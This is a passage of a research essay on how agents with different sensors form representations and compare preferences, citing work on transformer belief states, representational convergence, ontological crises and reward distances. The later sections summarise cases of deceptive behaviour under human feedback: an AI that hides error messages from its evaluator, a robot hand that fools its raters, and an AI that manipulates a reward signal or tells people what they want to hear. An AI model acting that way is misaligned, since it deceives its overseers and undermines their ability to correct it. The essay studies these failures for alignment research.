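F's agent can work out n from the flips, but n describes G's agent only if G's agent predicts optimally. A real predictor may keep more or less information than it needs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from sources with a few hidden states. They then used linear regression to look for the optimal observer's belief state in the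 networks' activations, the numbers they compute internally.

The Mess3 source has three hidden states and three symbols, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues used regression to find the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and repeated the regression.

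The other source repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer who doesn't know where a group of three begins can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol odds. So a network trained only to predict the next symbol also represented differences that affect only later symbols.

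Shai and colleagues explain that this geometry belongs to the observed process rather than to the hidden mechanism, because infinitely many mechanisms can produce the same symbols and the network sees only the symbols. They therefore expect the network to learn beliefs over a minimal generator of those symbols. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size state from step to step and has to keep all the predictive information in it. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so the argument that it must do the same is weaker. Linearity isn't guaranteed either, since a hand-built transformer solves the XOR task without a linear belief state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) nevertheless reports that both recurrent networks and transformers learn belief states in linear form.

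In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in ordinary language models. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov sources. They designed 30 of the sources for the study, so these were probably not in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the later activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the source and the model.

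A high R² can mislead because a flexible enough regression might fit almost any target. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the shuffling test to check for this, as do Balcells and colleagues, whose shuffled probes scored extremely low. For some sources, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than next-letter probabilities could explain. But sequences with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high scores, so part of the fit doesn't depend on the full belief state.

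Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use these states. They replaced the activations at the last ten letters with activations for a different belief, and the model's prediction moved towards what the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. However, the inserted belief also carries the next-letter odds, and it is still unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

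One of their experiments comes close to testing whether a predictor retains another observer's beliefs. They used probes to try to recover, from the activations produced by one source's letters, the beliefs of an observer who attributes the same letters to a different source of the same family. The probes recovered these beliefs more accurately than a linear fit from the correct beliefs could. Some of the extra accuracy may come from nonlinear functions of the correct beliefs, but the result suggests that language models keep more than the minimal state.

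Networks can also use fewer dimensions than a joint belief would need. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into a single symbol, one of 432. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each need only 10 in total. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The network had learned to represent the processes separately, although nothing in the symbols marked them.

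Each symbol then had probability ε of being replaced by a random one. The observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level tested, the networks first settled on roughly 10 dimensions and only later, if at all, expanded to capture the correlations. Part-way through training, a network can therefore have a simpler state than optimal prediction requires.

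### Whether networks trained on different data converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It treats images and text as two projections of one world. As networks get larger and have to solve more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for every task, so successful networks should become more alike. If this convergence continues without limit, the choice of sensor should matter less and less.

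Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by taking an item, finding its nearest neighbors in each network's internal space and counting how many the two networks share. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks agreed more closely with each other. On captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more closely with vision models. They acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its color, so different sensors may never lead to identical representations.

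Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that some common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions in which similarities can arise by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling which image went with which caption and recalculating the scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, though different networks still placed the same items near each other, at different distances.

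Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors in a collection of that size, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% in the larger collections. In a large collection, an image model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches it with another of the same make.

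Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement between image and language models on the ordering of all the distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between image models. Models within each group agreed well about fine detail, so the remaining difference isn't random error.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) defend a broader form of convergence. They note that earlier tests compared neighbors at the local scale but distances at the global scale. As a global counterpart to neighbors, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After the same correction for chance, more capable networks agreed more about both neighbors and these links. The trend faded at both scales when the researchers also required distances to match.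 Networks therefore seem to converge more on which things are related than on a common geometry, though Koepke and colleagues' result suggests that this agreement about relations is weak at fine resolution.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) predicts this kind of partial agreement. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, and Bosch and colleagues doubt that more brain capacity or data would give a bee human representations. They expect systems to share representations where their sensors, goals and surroundings overlap, and to differ systematically elsewhere. They also allow that some features may be universal. A solid obstacle is a plausible natural latent because echolocation, vision and touch can all detect it.

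Similarity scores are also limited as evidence of what an agent believes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone can't establish what a representation is about, because an internal state may track several things that occur together. Behavior and internal representation also don't always determine each other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that in two-layer linear networks, different representations can produce the same function, and the same representations can support different functions.

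### An experiment that changes only the sensor

None of these experiments trains otherwise identical networks on the same source through different sensors and then compares their states. Image and language models differ in architecture and training data as well as in the type of input they receive. Koepke and colleagues changed how much of an image the caption described, but only after training. The noisy-symbol experiment by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues comes closest, because it keeps the same five processes while changing the channel. But the researchers measured how many dimensions each network used and didn't compare the states of networks trained on different channels.

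Two robotics papers, *UniTac-NV* (2025) and *TactX* (2026), use different touch sensors on the same kinds of contact, which suits this question, but both train the sensors' representations to match. So they show that a shared code is possible, but not that networks would find one independently.

A direct test could use the coin flips. Researchers would generate one long series, record it through F, through G and through both together, and train identical transformers on each record. Several networks per sensor, with different random starting weights, would show how much networks differ when their sensors don't. Probes would then look for the latest flip and for p, the probability that G's agent gives to the latest flip having been 1. If each network kept only its minimal state, the best possible scores would be:

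| Network trained on | Minimal state | R² for the latest flip | R² for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| G | the count n | 0.41 | 1 |
| F and G together | the latest flip | 1 | 0.41 |

The value 0.41 is the variance of p divided by the variance of the flip, and it measures how well either predicts the other. Each network takes the latest reading as input, so the F-network would probably contain the latest flip whether or not it is needed, and this alone could give a score of 0.41 for p. A score above 0.41 for p in the F-network or the pooled network would be evidence that the network retains part of what G's agent believes. An untrained network would be a further control, because even random weights mix in some earlier readings.

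Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a correct state for each network. *Sensor-Conditioned Representation Learning via Scene-Relevant Observation Quotients* (2026) evaluates a representation by the distinctions its sensor supports, after removing irrelevant effects such as instrument drift. By that standard, the G-network's failure to identify the latest flip is not an error.

The same design could test convergence in the two-bit world with the slow shared bit s. One group of networks would read x and s, and another would read y and s. Larger networks and longer training could make the two groups represent s more similarly, but could not help the first group learn y or the second learn x.

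## Comparing preferences held over different states

On the usual account, two agents want the same thing if they rank states in the same order. A utility function expresses such a ranking by giving each state a number. Comparing two utility functions therefore requires a common list of states, which agents with different sensors don't have.

### Whose state a preference depends on

In the coin-flip example, sensor F reports the latest flip and sensor G reports 1 if the last two flips were both 1. Suppose somebody wants G's last three readings to have been 0. G's agent can express this as a preference about its current state, the number n of 0-readings since the last 1. The preference is satisfied when n is at least 3, which happens half the time. F's agent can tell from its record whether the preference is satisfied, by checking that the last four flips contain no two 1s in a row. But F's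 agent has only one causal state, so no function of that state can express the preference, and it has to be defined over the agent's history instead.

Whether a utility function can explain behavior also depends on the states it is defined over. Suppose a machine keeps a lamp on exactly when G's last three readings were 0. With G's states, the machine maximizes a simple utility of the current state and the lamp setting. With F's single state, any such utility either always ranks the same setting higher or ranks both equally. Because the machine keeps switching, only the utility that ranks them equally fits, and it would fit any other behavior too.

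F's agent can express the preference if it enlarges its state. To predict both its own readings and whether the condition will hold, it must track the latest flip and how recently two 1s came in a row. This takes four causal states and 1.91 bits of memory, whereas predicting F's readings alone takes no memory.

Now suppose somebody wants the latest flip to be 1. After one, two and three 0-readings, G's agent gives this a probability of 0, 1/2 and 1/3, although the latest reading is 0 each time. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that a reward defined only on the latest observation can't distinguish histories like these. They define the reward on the agent's belief b instead, as the average

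r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over the hidden states s, and a is the action. A preference about something hidden thus becomes a function of G's current state, but only as an average.

### Translating a utility function

An agent may also have to translate its goal when it replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal loses its meaning. The agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and any input is only a proxy that the agent may try to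 manipulate.

De Blanc instead fits maps between the old model and the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a matrix Tᵃ of transition probabilities for each action a, and a matrix A that gives the probability of each reading in each state. The map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and ψ turns each old state into a distribution over new ones. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities that φ gives them.

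Good maps let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar readings. De Blanc therefore looks for the φ and ψ that minimize

Σ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + Σ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

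where the sums run over actions, 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The published formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

The algorithm is hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Because it can get stuck at a local optimum, de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result.

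The test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from the new model to the old one matches each end to the same end, the second cell to the second and the fourth to the third, and splits the middle cell about evenly between the old model's two inner cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four cells, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one.

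The method assumes that both models have the same actions and readings, and de Blanc leaves replaced sensors and different time steps to others. The method would mislead the x-agent and the y-agent in the two-bit world. Both sensors report 0 or 1, so the last two terms would favor pairing x = 1 with y = 1 merely because the labels match.

An observer with both records can do better by using the actual probabilities. If the first agent's utility is u, its translation into the second agent's states is

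u′(s) = Σ u(r) Pr(r | s),

where r runs over the first agent's states and s is the second agent's state.

### Three comparisons, three answers

Translation is one way to compare two agents' preferences. Another is to compare them only over variables that both agents can read. A third is to express both utilities in terms of the pooled record, which contains both agents' readings.

The three methods can disagree, for example in the version of the two-bit world with a third, slowly changing bit s that both agents see. A human sees s and y and has utility s + 3y, while an AI sees s and x and has utility s + 3x. Averaging each utility over the bit the other agent can't see replaces its 3x or 3y term with 1.5.

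| Method | Human's utility | AI's utility | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only over s | s + 1.5 | s + 1.5 | 1 |
| Translate the human's utility into the AI's states | s + 1.5 | s + 3x | 0.32 |
| Compare on the pooled record | s + 3y | s + 3x | 0.10 |

The first comparison is correct about s, but s accounts for only 10% of the variance in the human's utility. The pooled comparison is the most complete, but only someone with both agents' readings can make it.

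It may also need the whole pooled record, because the pooled causal state can leave out what an agent cares about. For F and G together, that state is the latest flip, which doesn't show whether G's last three readings were 0. Defining utilities over whole histories avoids this problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) defines human preferences over entire trajectories for a related reason, to allow for preferences that don't break down into rewards for single steps.

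### A human who wants y and an AI that sees x

In a version of the example without s, the human sees y and wants y = 1, while the AI sees only x. The two agents share no variable, so the second method has nothing to compare. Translation gives the human's goal a utility of 1/2 in both of the AI's states, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is.

Other goals have the same translation:

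| Utility on the pooled states | Its value to an agent that sees only x | What the agent would do if it could see y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if y = 1 | 1/2 in both states | toggle y whenever y is 0 |
| 1 if y = 0 | 1/2 in both states | toggle y whenever y is 1 |
| always 1/2 | 1/2 in both states | anything |

As long as the AI sees only x and nobody else changes y, it has no reason to act differently whether it shares the human's goal, opposes it or doesn't care about it, so the human can't tell indifference from agreement or opposition.

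The AI can still do harm. Suppose the human also has buttons and toggles y whenever it is 0, so that y is 1 at 70% of steps. If the AI also presses "toggle y" at every step, the proportion falls to 30%, at least until the human notices and compensates. An AI whose only states are x = 0 and x = 1 cannot represent this harm, because "toggle y" and "wait" are the same action for it.

The direct fix is to give the AI a sensor for y, which can be imperfect. If the sensor is right 80% of the time and the AI toggles y whenever the latest reading is 0, then y is 1 at 62% of steps with no help from the human. The figure would be 50% without a sensor for y and 70% with a perfect one. A sensor for z = x XOR y would work as well as one for y, because the AI can combine its readings with x.

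Alternatively, the human could report y through a signal that both can read. The AI would have to learn what the signal means, and the signal would have to keep tracking y. If the AI can influence the signal directly, it may do that instead of changing y. De Blanc raises this objection to goals defined on inputs. The human could also forbid the AI to press "toggle y". This rule needs no new sensor, since the AI knows which buttons it presses, but someone who can see y has to know that the rule is needed. The rule also stops the AI from pressing the button when doing so would help.

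### Distances between reward functions

Most measures of how much two reward functions differ assume that both are defined over the same states and actions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one such measure, called EPIC. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best, then calculates a distance from the correlation between the two rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) continues this line of work and also defines both rewards over the same states and actions.

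*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between reward functions that also account for how actions change the state. Each reward function is standardized and rescaled to length 1, and the distance is measured between the results. The paper proves that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the most an agent could lose by optimizing one reward function instead of the other.

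These measures could compare the human and the AI on the pooled states, but indifference needs care. EPIC's formula fails for a constant reward because its correlation with any other reward is undefined. STARC leaves a constant reward at zero instead of rescaling it. If STARC uses the same norm to rescale rewards and to measure distance, the human's reward is at distance 1 from a constant reward and distance 2 from its own opposite, so indifference falls midway between agreement and opposition. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2022 theorem that if two reward functions never strictly rank two policies in opposite orders, either they order all policies alike or at least one of them is indifferent between all policies. Finding no such conflict therefore doesn't establish agreement.

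Newer distances don't need shared states. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, compare a state s in one problem with a state s′ in another by

d(s, s′) = max { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW },

where the maximum is over actions, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. W is the lowest average distance d that one can achieve by pairing the possible next states of the two problems. The two agents need the same set of actions but not the same states. Tao and colleagues prove that d limits how much the best achievable values of s and s′ can differ, and they use it to bound the loss when an agent carries a policy from one problem to the other.

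A small distance doesn't mean that the agents want the same thing. Suppose a rival also sees y but wants it to be 0. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns the human's problem into the rival's, so the distance between the human's state y = 1 and the rival's state y = 0 is zero. With γ = 0.9, the distance between any of the human's states and any state of the indifferent AI is 5, so by this measure the rival is closer to the human than the AI is. That makes sense for policy transfer, since the human could use the rival's policy with the labels swapped. But agents with matching problems can still conflict, as two people do when they want the same seat.

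*TERRA* (2026) also does not require shared actions. It compares the pattern of distances within each problem, and under certain scaling assumptions the mismatch sets a minimum error for any map between them. Like the distance of Tao and colleagues, it detects matching structure whether or not the agents want the same outcome.

The scale of the rewards also complicates the comparison, because doubling every reward leaves an agent's behavior unchanged. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) considers choosing the relative scale that minimizes the distance between two problems. But that scale may shrink one of the rewards to zero, which makes the comparison meaningless.

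### Feedback from a human who can't see everything

So far the AI has had the poorer sensor, but the human's may be worse. Lang and Forré describe an early case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and rewarded it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI uses people's choices between pairs of outcomes to learn what they want. In the paper's model, the human sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and tends to choose the option with the higher expected return, where return is the total reward for a whole sequence of states. Standard training ignores the human's limited view, so it favors whatever looks best to the human.

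They prove that this leads to two kinds of failure. Assume that each state always gives the human the same observation, and compare a policy that only looks best with one that really is best. The first policy must show at least one of the following:

- Deceptive inflation: the human overestimates it more, and it looks better than the truly best policy.
- Overjustification: the human underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

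In one example, an AI installs software and can hide the error messages. It learns to hide them if the human isn't suspicious enough of a clean log. In another, a successful installation leaves no message. If the human is too suspicious when no message appears, the AI learns to produce long logs that the human would prefer not to read.

Even if we know exactly what the human believes, their feedback may not be enough to identify the true return. Let B be the matrix that averages a return over everything the human thinks may have happened. If G is the true return and BG′ = 0, then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices in every comparison. The feedback determines the return only up to a constant and any such G′ that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity.

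In the two-bit world, suppose the AI sees both bits while the human sees only x. A reward function on the four microstates consists of four numbers, but the human's choices depend only on the average reward at x = 0 and at x = 1, so two of the four dimensions are lost. A preference for y = 1 lies entirely in the lost dimensions, so it would not affect the human's feedback.

Lang and colleagues tested a correction with a simulated human whose beliefs the learning system knew. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four settings. The corrected version led to the right one in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors about the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

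People don't form beliefs about every detail of an AI's environment, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of the features a person cares about. In one example, an evaluator judges four pieces of code and fails to notice a security flaw in one of them. The feedback is consistent with the evaluator assigning any value to security flaws, including a positive one. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice determines that value, even though the evaluator still misjudges the other piece. For this, the learning system needs information about which flaws the evaluator noticed.

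Assumptions about the human's values can sometimes replace a missing observation. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who watches a small grid from one side. Knowing that this person doesn't care how the scene is oriented is enough to remove the ambiguity. In the two-bit world, a human who sees only x could reveal the value of y if the AI knew that the human values the two bits equally and separately.

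The learning system doesn't always need to know the human's features exactly, either. Lang and Forré prove that a richer set of features can replace the human's if a linear map turns the richer features into the human's and preserves the human's beliefs about each observation. If the richer model leaves no ambiguity, the learning system can infer the correct return from it. They suggest that the internal features of large AI models might be rich enough, but leave testing this to later work.

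Another approach is to ask the AI about what the human can't see. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. It requires finding out what the AI believes and translating that into human concepts. If the AI sees y and the human sees only x, the human can check the AI's answers about x but not its answers about y. An AI that reports y honestly can therefore get the same score as one that says what the human wants to hear.

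When the AI has the poorer sensor, it can misunderstand what people want as well as what is going on. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) separates these errors in a simulated walking robot. Noise in the observations used to infer the task made the system misidentify its task, and noise in the observations used to predict and act made it misidentify its state. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in a learned reward, under conditions that keep the AI's errors about hidden states from building up. One part of their bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part, which comes from the AI's faulty model of the hidden states, doesn't. In the two-bit world, the choices of a human who cares about y would look like coin tosses to an AI that sees only x, so even a perfect model wouldn't help it.

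### What behavior reveals about preferences

A human who can't rely on feedback might instead watch what the AI does. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when somebody alters their environment in many different ways. An observer who knows such an agent's goal can infer its model of the environment from its choices. But without further assumptions, an observer who knows neither the goal nor the model can't recover both, because many pairs of goal and model produce the same behavior.

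In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an AI's past behavior predicts its choices in a new situation. They assume the AI maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effect of each of its decisions in the original environment. An observer sees the decisions, their results and the utility the AI obtains.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients with high or normal blood pressure. Its next patients are on another drug that has fixed their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of these patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. An observer doesn't know which model the AI has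 learned, and so can't rule out either choice.

Some data allow an observer to rule out a decision, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of change. But if the AI knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can never use past behavior to rule out any decision.

These results assume that the observer can see the AI's real utility. If the AI has learned some other goal, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the visible one, then past behavior puts no limit on the AI's preferences in the new situation. Partial knowledge narrows the range a little. In the medical example, the AI's preference for treatment 1 could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 when the observer sees the real utility. If the observer knows only that the AI counts at least 90% of visible successes as successes, the range widens to −0.64 to 0.82.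 With no knowledge, it is −1 to 1.

In the two-bit world, a new sensor corresponds to the new situation. However long the human watches an AI that sees only x, they can't tell from the record whether the AI would keep y at 1 or at 0 once it could see y.

### How much shared variables cover

Bosch and colleagues expect bees and humans to represent the world differently however capable they are, which is a reason to treat sensor differences as a deep obstacle to shared values. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) adds a formal reason. It bounds the loss an agent suffers from using a simplified model based on its own observations. The bound is useful when rewards depend on what the agent can observe, but it can become arbitrarily large when they depend on distinctions it can't observe. People care about such distinctions, for example whether there are hidden error messages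 or unnoticed security flaws.

Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic. They think different agents normally form the same concepts, at least to a large extent, partly because people can interpret much of the structure inside neural networks and engineers can graft or merge parts of different networks. If the things people care about are mostly natural latents, agents with different sensors should still be able to refer to them. This is plausible for large, lasting facts that leave many traces, such as whether a bridge has collapsed, but less plausible for facts that leave few traces or that somebody has a reason to hide.

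Two agents that can refer to the same things may still value them differently, and an agent that values only some of what matters can neglect or damage the rest. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found that optimizing a reward that omits some relevant features can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad. The two-bit world has a mild version of this problem. Suppose there is only one set of buttons, and whoever controls it can press one button per step. An AI that is indifferent to y and uses the buttons to keep x at 1 succeeds at 90% of steps, but y is at 1 only half the time. If the human controlled the buttons instead, they could keep y at 1 at 70% of steps.

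Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much of what people want depends on the concepts they share with AI systems. The evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite shows that there are many such concepts, but it doesn't measure how much depends on them. In the earlier example with the slow bit s, the human and the AI agreed completely about the variable they shared, but it accounted for only a tenth of the variation in what the human wanted.
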